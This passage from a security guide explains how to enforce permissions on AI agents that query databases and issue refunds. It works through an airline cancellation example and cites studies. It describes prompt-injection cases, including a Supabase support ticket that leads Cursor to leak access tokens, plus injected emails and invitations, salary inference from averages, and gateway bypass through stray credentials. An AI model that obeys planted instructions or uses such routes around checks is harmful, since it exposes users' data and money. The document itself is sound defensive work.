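Row-level security gives no protection if the agent's role is exempt from it. In 2025, a team at General Analysis demonstrated this with Supabase, a service that hosts Postgres databases for app developers. Willison (2025) summarizes the demonstration in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. A developer asks the coding tool Cursor to list the latest support tickets. Cursor reaches the database through Supabase's MCP server, under a role that bypasses row-level security. One ticket contains instructions from an attacker. Cursor follows them by reading a private table of access tokens and copying its contents into the ticket, where the attacker can see them.

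This was a demonstration, not a real theft. Supabase stated in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. The company also objected that MCP does not bypass row-level security, but acknowledged that the server in this case had run with higher privileges. The row-level security policies still applied to ordinary users, but the agent was exempt from them.

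Supabase now recommends a read-only mode, in which queries run as a Postgres user without write access and the server disables its other tools for making changes. Developers can also restrict the server to one project; otherwise, it can reach every project in the organization. The server adds a warning to query results telling the model not to follow instructions in the data, but Supabase calls this "not foolproof".

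As Willison notes, read-only mode stops the agent from writing to the ticket, which was the attacker's way of getting the data out. But the agent can still read the private table, and if it also has a tool that sends email or opens web addresses, the data could leak through that tool.

### Row, time and cost limits

Limits on a query reduce the damage it can do, but they don't make it legitimate. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems that answer questions by querying databases and running code. One attack led a system called LAMBDA to combine every row of one table with every row of another, each with 13.8 million rows. LAMBDA had no way to cancel the query and stopped responding for 30 minutes.

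A time limit would have ended that query. The tool server should enforce the limit itself by cancelling the query when time runs out, since SQL written by the model may be able to change a limit set within the database session. The server can also get the database's estimate of how much work a query will take and refuse queries that would take too much, although these estimates are sometimes far off.

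A row limit applies only to the rows a query returns, so a query can still read the whole table to calculate one total. An agent limited to 100 rows per query can also ask for the next 100, unless the server adds up the rows across the session.

### Analysts and coding agents

Some work requires queries that nobody could have prepared in advance. An airline analyst may want to know whether passengers who rebooked after last month's storm later avoided the same connecting airport. A coding agent has to create tables, test queries and learn from the errors. Datadog Security Labs acknowledges that agents often need more open-ended tools than traditional security would allow, and Bogliolo recommends templates for recurring requests, not for open exploration.

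For such work, the airline can let a coding agent write its own SQL, but only against an isolated copy of the live database, which the agent may change or destroy. A program replaces names, email addresses and payment details with invented ones before the data enters the copy. A rare combination of route, date and seat may still identify a passenger.

Supabase likewise advises never connecting agents directly to production data. But it observes that many people who build apps with AI have no separate test database and develop on the live one. Advice alone won't protect them, so it would help if hosting services gave agents a copy of the database by default.

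The coding agent saves its finished SQL in a file for a person to review. A separate program then runs the approved file with its own credential, so the agent never holds one that can change live data. Reviewers may miss a mistake in a long statement, just as people approve dangerous commands in a coding session. The airline can help them by running the file on the copy first and showing how many reservations it changes, because an unexpected total of 41,000 is easier to question than a missing condition in the SQL.

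For smaller changes, a server can request confirmation during the call. In the Model Context Protocol's announcement of its July 2026 version, Supabase's head of product said the new pause-and-answer mechanism would let Supabase's tools request confirmation before a query that deletes data.

Analysts often need real figures, which a masked copy may not contain. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a design in which the model writes the query and the code for a chart, and ordinary software runs both and shows the chart to the analyst. No model reads the rows, so none can follow instructions hidden in them. The drawback is that the model can't follow up on odd results.

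### What still leaks through reads

A series of permitted queries can reveal a forbidden fact. Suppose an analyst's agent may calculate average salaries but not list them. It finds that the ten people in a crew earn an average of $60,000, and that the nine who joined before this year earn an average of $58,000. The newest member's salary is then

```text
10 × $60,000 − 9 × $58,000 = $78,000
```

Both queries follow the rule that salaries may appear only inside an average. Requiring at least five people in each group would not help, since the groups have ten and nine. Fei and Yang give a simpler example: a role that may not read salaries but may read hourly wages and hours worked. Their benchmark does not count this as a violation, so its figures leave out this kind of leak.

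Wang and colleagues therefore argue that systems should track what an agent has disclosed over a whole session rather than judge each query separately. In their tests of two commercial services, Databricks Genie and Google's BigQuery agent, some sequences of harmless-looking queries revealed protected information. They also ran 14 kinds of attack on one open-source system with four different models, and no model blocked all 14.

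Tracking disclosure is difficult in practice because the server would have to work out what each new answer reveals when combined with all the earlier ones. The airline could instead publish a fixed set of averages, or add a little random noise to each result so that subtracting one from another no longer gives an exact salary. Both options make the agent less useful to an honest analyst. The noise has to stay the same when the agent repeats a query, or the agent could cancel it out by averaging the answers.

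## Where the checks run, and one call followed through them

The airline's checks run in several programs. The tool server verifies the token and the approved intent, while the database uses the query template to check who owns the booking. Where a check runs determines what information it can use and who could switch it off.

### Runtime, gateway or backend

An enforcement point can sit inside the agent runtime, in a separate gateway between the runtime and the backend, or at the backend. The airline's tool server acts as a gateway because it runs separately from the runtime and is the only component that holds the database password.

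| | Inside the runtime | Separate gateway | Backend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The whole conversation | Only what another program supplies, such as int-310 | Usually nothing |
| Arguments | As the model wrote them | As the runtime sent them | As the gateway's query contains them |
| State of the booking | Whatever earlier tool results contained | Current when the gateway looks it up | Current at the moment of the change |
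| What a compromised runtime could do | Skip the check or give it false data | Send false arguments and misuse customers' tokens | Nothing directly, if it has no credential for the backend |
| What the check misses | Calls from other programs | Calls that take another route | Whether the customer asked for the change |

Surapani and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which moving a check away from the model and closer to the resource makes it harder to avoid but gives it less context. To illustrate this, they invent a case in which a user asks a calendar assistant to summarize the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The task permits only reading the calendar. The enforcement point allows the calendar lookup, labels the invitation's text as untrusted, and denies both the salary lookup and the email. It records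 the denials in a hash-chained log linked to the user's session. The user can then confirm the denial, approve the action once, or narrow its scope.

Neither denial requires a filter to recognize the invitation as malicious, but the outcome depends on where the check runs. A wrapper around the email tool can block outside recipients, but it can't distinguish this email from one the user requested. Neither can a gateway at the mail service, unless the call carries information about the task. A check in the runtime can trace the request to the invitation, but it does nothing if a sub-agent reaches the mail service by another route. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks in several places.

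A compromised runtime is dangerous even when the gateway works correctly, because the runtime holds tokens for every customer with an open chat. The approved intent limits what the runtime can do with those tokens only if the runtime can't write the intent. The airline's website should therefore send each customer message directly to the program that creates intents, as well as to the runtime.

Errico considers two other places to run the checks. A monitor in the operating system's kernel is very hard to bypass, but it receives low-level operations such as opening a connection, so it can't distinguish a cancellation from a fare lookup. If the agent runs entirely on a vendor's servers, the customer has to rely on the vendor to call the customer's policy service before every action.

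### Leaving no other route

Complete mediation is the principle that every attempt to use a protected object must pass a check. A gateway is worthless if an agent can bypass it. For example, if the password for `svc-agent` is also in a configuration file on the runtime's machine, an agent with a shell can read it, connect directly to the database and cancel any booking. The PocketOS agent found its token in much the same way.

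The airline can keep the password on the tool server and have the database refuse connections from any other machine the agent can use. It should test this by trying to connect from the runtime's machine, because a diagram of the intended route doesn't show that the other routes are closed.

*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng, 2026) describes MasuGate, a program that keeps a policy decision valid until the action takes effect. Its guarantee covers only changes that go through MasuGate or follow the same coordination rules. An administrator's script that edits the database directly could invalidate a decision MasuGate has just made.

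### The cancellation from request to refund

At 10:01:05, the website passes on u-204's request to cancel R-5113 and refund $420, and ordinary code creates int-310. The model then produces the tool call. The client sends it with the customer's token in a header and the trace identifier in the metadata. From there, the call passes through these steps:

| Step | Where | Question | Data used | Answer |
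|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool server | Is the token valid? | u-204, `service-agent`, s-77, expiry at 10:05:00, proof of the key | Yes |
| 2 | Tool server | Are the arguments well formed, and is the ID on the session's list? | R-5113, $420, IDs listed for u-204 in s-77 | Yes |
| 3 | Database | Does u-204 own a booking that allows this refund? | Owner u-204, status booked, $420 refundable, version 12 | Yes |
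| 4 | Tool server | Does the approved intent allow the call? | int-310: R-5113, at most $420, no cancellation used yet | Yes, and the server reserves the one cancellation |
| 5 | Tool server | Does the call need confirmation? | The airline may be unable to restore the seat | Yes, so the server stores the call and its digest, `6be2...0c` |
| 6 | Customer's phone | Does u-204 approve? | Flight, date and refund from the database | Yes, with a signature on apr-52 |
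| 7 | Tool server | Are the permissions still valid? | Token, int-310, apr-52, digest | Yes, and the server marks apr-52 as used |
| 8 | Database | Is the booking unchanged? | R-5113, u-204, $420, version 12 | Yes, so the database cancels it |
| 9 | Payment company | Has this refund already happened? | $420 and a refund identifier | No, so the company issues refund rf-610 |

The tool server logs each decision before the call continues and adds the result at the end. The result then goes back to the model, which generates a message telling u-204 that the flight is cancelled.

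Step 1 comes first because the later checks compare the call with the verified customer. The customer's confirmation comes after the automatic checks so that nobody has to read a request that the server would refuse. Step 7 repeats some checks because u-204 may take several minutes to answer. For example, an approval at 10:05:30 would arrive before apr-52 expires at 10:06:12 but after the original token has expired, so the runtime would have to obtain a new token for the same customer and session.

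The cancellation comes before the refund because the database can still reject a call at step 8, and the airline may be unable to recover money it has already sent. Steps 3 and 4, however, could be swapped without changing which calls get through.

Suppose the hotel's email leads the model to request cancellation of R-5120 instead. The token is valid, an earlier search put the ID on the list, and u-204 owns the booking, so the call passes the first three steps. It fails at step 4 because int-310 lists only R-5113, so u-204 never receives a confirmation request. The server logs the refusal and returns an error telling the agent to ask the customer.

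If the program that wrote int-310 had included R-5120 by mistake, the call would reach step 6. The page would show the Wednesday flight to Madrid, and the outcome would depend on whether u-204 noticed the mistake.

### When the booking changes after the check

A decision that is correct at step 3 can be wrong by step 8, for instance if a staff member moves R-5113 to Tuesday while the confirmation page is open. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault.

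The remedy is to make the check part of the change. With the values written out, the database runs:

```sql
UPDATE reservations
SET status = 'cancelled', refund_due_usd = 420, version = 13
WHERE id = 'R-5113'
  AND owner = 'u-204'
  AND status = 'booked'
  AND refundable_usd >= 420
  AND version = 12
```

The staff member's edit would already have raised the version to 13, so this statement would change nothing. The server would then show u-204 the new flight and ask again. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system, ZTAC, that also checks twice. ZTAC identifies the target object before deciding, then confirms during the operation that the call reaches that object.

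A version number on one booking doesn't protect a limit that several calls share. In Peng's example, a team has spent 9 of its 10 daily credits, and two agents each request a transfer of 1 credit from different accounts. Both checks read a total of 9 and allow the transfer, so the team spends 11 credits. The airline would have the same problem if two cancellation calls arrived together and int-310 was still unused when each was checked. Step 4 therefore reserves the cancellation instead of only reading the count.

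Peng tested this with 256 competing operations, of which only 50 could validly go through. A simple check followed by the action let through 79.4 on average. The policy engine Cedar, which received the current total as part of each request, let through 80.8. The excess came from the total changing after Cedar's decision, which nothing in that set-up prevented, and not from Cedar's rules. MasuGate let through exactly 50, as did a single lock on all operations and a hand-written database transaction. MasuGate locks only the data that a decision depends on, whereas a single lock makes unrelated work wait and a hand-written transaction makes the policy hard to find in the code. MasuGate can also reserve part of a budget while a person considers a request.

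*Mind the Gap* (2025) looks for this fault in sequences of tool calls. A model labels pairs of tools where the second call relies on state that the first has checked, and a monitor halts risky sequences or replaces them with one combined tool. Rashidi (2026) reports in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* that these measures, together with prompt rewriting, reduced the share of runs with the fault from 12% to 8%. A condition in the database should be more reliable, because it doesn't depend on a model recognizing the risky pair.

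Agents that operate websites through a browser often can't use such a condition. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies pages that change after the agent has chosen where to click but before the click takes effect, so the click does something the agent didn't intend. The airline's agent avoids this by calling a tool instead of clicking on a page.

### When a check or a refund times out

If the tool server gets no answer from the intent store at step 4, it should refuse the call. Errico's specification forbids a mode in which calls go ahead without a policy check, and it denies suspended actions by default when they time out. While the intent store is down, the airline's agent can still look up fares, but it can't make cancellations, so staff have to handle them by phone. An attacker could also cause refusals on purpose. Surapani and colleagues warn that a flood of borderline calls might exhaust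 a system that evaluates risky calls more thoroughly.

If the payment company doesn't reply at step 9, the tool server should repeat the request with the same refund identifier, so that the company returns rf-610 instead of paying twice. The server has to create that identifier and store it with the call, because if the model supplied a new one on each attempt, the company would treat every attempt as a new refund. The `refund_due_usd` field keeps a record of what u-204 is owed even if the tool server crashes.

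### Seven requirements and three configurations

Surapani and colleagues derive seven requirements from their survey and apply them to three configurations. The first is an MCP server that uses OAuth 2.1 within one organization, and the second is Amazon Bedrock Agents, a managed cloud service. In the third, an agent at one company delegates work to an agent at another, and the two companies share no login system or logs.

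| Requirement | MCP with OAuth 2.1 | Bedrock Agents | Two companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every call traces back through a verified chain of principals | Partial | Substantial | None |
| Delegation states the permitted operations, objects and purpose | Substantial | Partial | None |
| No agent passes on more authority than it received | None | None | None |
| The task limits what the agent can learn by combining results | None | None | None |
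| Authority ends with the task and can be revoked | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| An independent control checks each call before it runs | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| Audit records resist tampering and lead back to a person | Partial | Substantial | None |

These ratings are judgements based on documentation, not test results. The third configuration is an illustration, and the survey found no documented example of it. Each rating covers only what the configuration provides by itself. For instance, the airline's narrower token for its fare-reading sub-agent would improve on the "None" for MCP in the third row.

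The low ratings all occur because the credential passed between programs identifies a caller and some permitted operations but doesn't contain the user's task. In Bedrock, one agent calls another with the permissions of its service role, rather than narrower permissions based on the user's request.

### Limits on many calls taken together

Of the requirements in the survey, the fourth is the least well covered. Surapani and colleagues rated ten families of mechanisms, and none covered it more than partially. For example, an assistant with permission to read a calendar, a contact list and email might work out a relationship that no single source reveals. In their checklist for new systems, they ask whether any two permitted tools could together disclose more than the task needs.

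This requirement concerns information, which is much harder to limit than money. The airline can prevent repeated refunds of R-5113 because the first one changes the booking's status. It can also cap a customer's daily refund total, provided it reserves each amount before approving the call. Some newer designs include general budgets. *Trident* (2026), for example, requires an ordinary tool call to pass an overall policy, a ceiling for the task and a narrower task policy, and it blocks actions once a cumulative budget runs out. None of these totals measures what an agent has inferred from the records it was allowed to read.

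Hossain and colleagues offer a partial answer by tracking where data came from. When an agent writes a file, their monitor records everything the agent used to make it, including data that may not have been copied into the file. So in their invoice case, `report.csv` stays linked to the raw invoice rows. Before the agent sends the file, the monitor compares that history with the user's instruction to send totals only. It returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown", and the gate blocks the last two.

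In tests with two small models, the gate reduced the number of malicious runs in which unsafe actions took effect from 52 to 6 of 120 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 58 to 7 for Qwen3-8B. In a separate test, the monitor detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 when it kept no record of those steps. It detected 60 when the attacks were adapted to it and 51 when some events were missing from its record. The method works best on files and messages with a known history. It would be harder to apply to a conclusion that the model reaches from several permitted sources.

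### The AARM specification

Errico's AARM is an attempt to define what any system of this kind must contain:

- A mediation component intercepts every action before it runs.
- A context store keeps the user's request, earlier actions and the sensitivity of the data the agent has read.
- A policy engine evaluates the action against fixed rules and that context.
- An approval service handles calls that need a person or more information.
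- A receipt generator signs a record of the action, the decision and the result.
- An export function, which is recommended but not required, sends events to security monitoring tools.

The policy engine can allow an action, deny it, change its arguments, require human approval, or defer it until more information arrives. If an action depends on the result of a deferred one, the system must defer it too. The system limits the number of deferred actions so that an agent can't fill the queue indefinitely. If the system can't determine how sensitive some data is, it must treat the data as most sensitive.

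An optional part of the specification measures how far an agent has drifted from its task. A model converts the request *r* and the action *a* into lists of numbers, and the system computes

```text
distance = 1 − cosine similarity(r, a)
```

This could detect an agent that opens strategy documents while preparing for a routine meeting. It probably wouldn't detect one that cancels R-5120 instead of R-5113, because the two calls differ by only two digits. Comparing the call exactly with int-310 works better in such cases.

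The specification treats the runtime as potentially compromised, yet it accepts a system that runs entirely inside the runtime as compliant. Such a system has the most context, but a compromised runtime could bypass it.

AARM describes how to verify each requirement but reports no tests of a working system. Errico leaves speed measurements to future work, but estimates that computing the distance could add tens to hundreds of milliseconds per action. Buyers can therefore use AARM as a checklist, but it provides no evidence that a compliant product stops attacks.

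### Three kinds of protection, studied separately

Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of the software around AI agents, mainly coding agents. Five propose ways to isolate an agent, six propose access controls, and two study changes that happen between a check and the use that follows it. None of the isolation or access-control papers compares the two kinds of method on a shared benchmark, so a developer can't tell from these papers whether a sandbox and a permission system stop the same attacks or different ones.

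Rashidi also finds the same fault under different names: a system checks something once and then relies on the result indefinitely. Some systems keep a permission after the subtask that needed it has ended, and others trust a tool's description after the server has changed it. The WhatsApp demonstration exploited this fault by having a server change a harmless description after installation. Another example is a flaw in Claude Code before version 1.0.111, which could run code from an untrusted folder before the user had accepted the trust dialog.

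Most of the proposed controls also assume that someone wrote the policy correctly. In one paper in the review, 69.0% to 98.6% of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub could be bypassed, depending on the kind of bypass. Those lists came from real projects, whereas designers usually test their defences against attacks they invented. Rashidi's search was not exhaustive, and eight of the 17 categories contain only one paper, so some of the missing comparisons may exist elsewhere.

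### Delay and lost work

The available measurements come from different tasks and machines, so they can't rank the designs. They do show which kinds of check are expensive:

| Check | Added delay | Effect on legitimate work |
|---|---|---|
| MAP's limit on each database server process | 28 microseconds per query on average | Median throughput fell by 13.6% |
| Intent certificates, without model calls | Median rose by 0.08 ms | – |
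| Policy check with signed records, from Nian and colleagues | Median of 8.3 ms | – |
| Data-history monitor from Hossain and colleagues | Median of 24 ms | Completed runs fell from 104 to 100 and from 110 to 106, of 120 each |
| aiAuthZ with a list of approved payees | – | Completed banking tasks fell from 100% to 80% |
| MetaPermit with Qwen3-235B | One extra model request per call | Completed tasks fell from 62.4% to 50.1% |
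| Intent certificates written by models | Slowest 5% of runs took at least 10 to 50 seconds in total | No task finished without review in 108 runs |

Checks in ordinary code add little delay compared with the time a model takes to write a call. Checks that use a model to interpret the request are slower and stop more legitimate work. Missing information also stops legitimate work. When Hossain and colleagues withheld some events from their monitor, it returned "unknown" more often, and the share of legitimate runs that finished fell to 76.7%.

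For the airline's cancellation, code can create int-310 without calling a model because u-204 typed the reservation number and the amount. Code can also run every check after that without a model. A vaguer request, such as "sort out my trip", would require calling a model or asking the customer a question before the first check could run.
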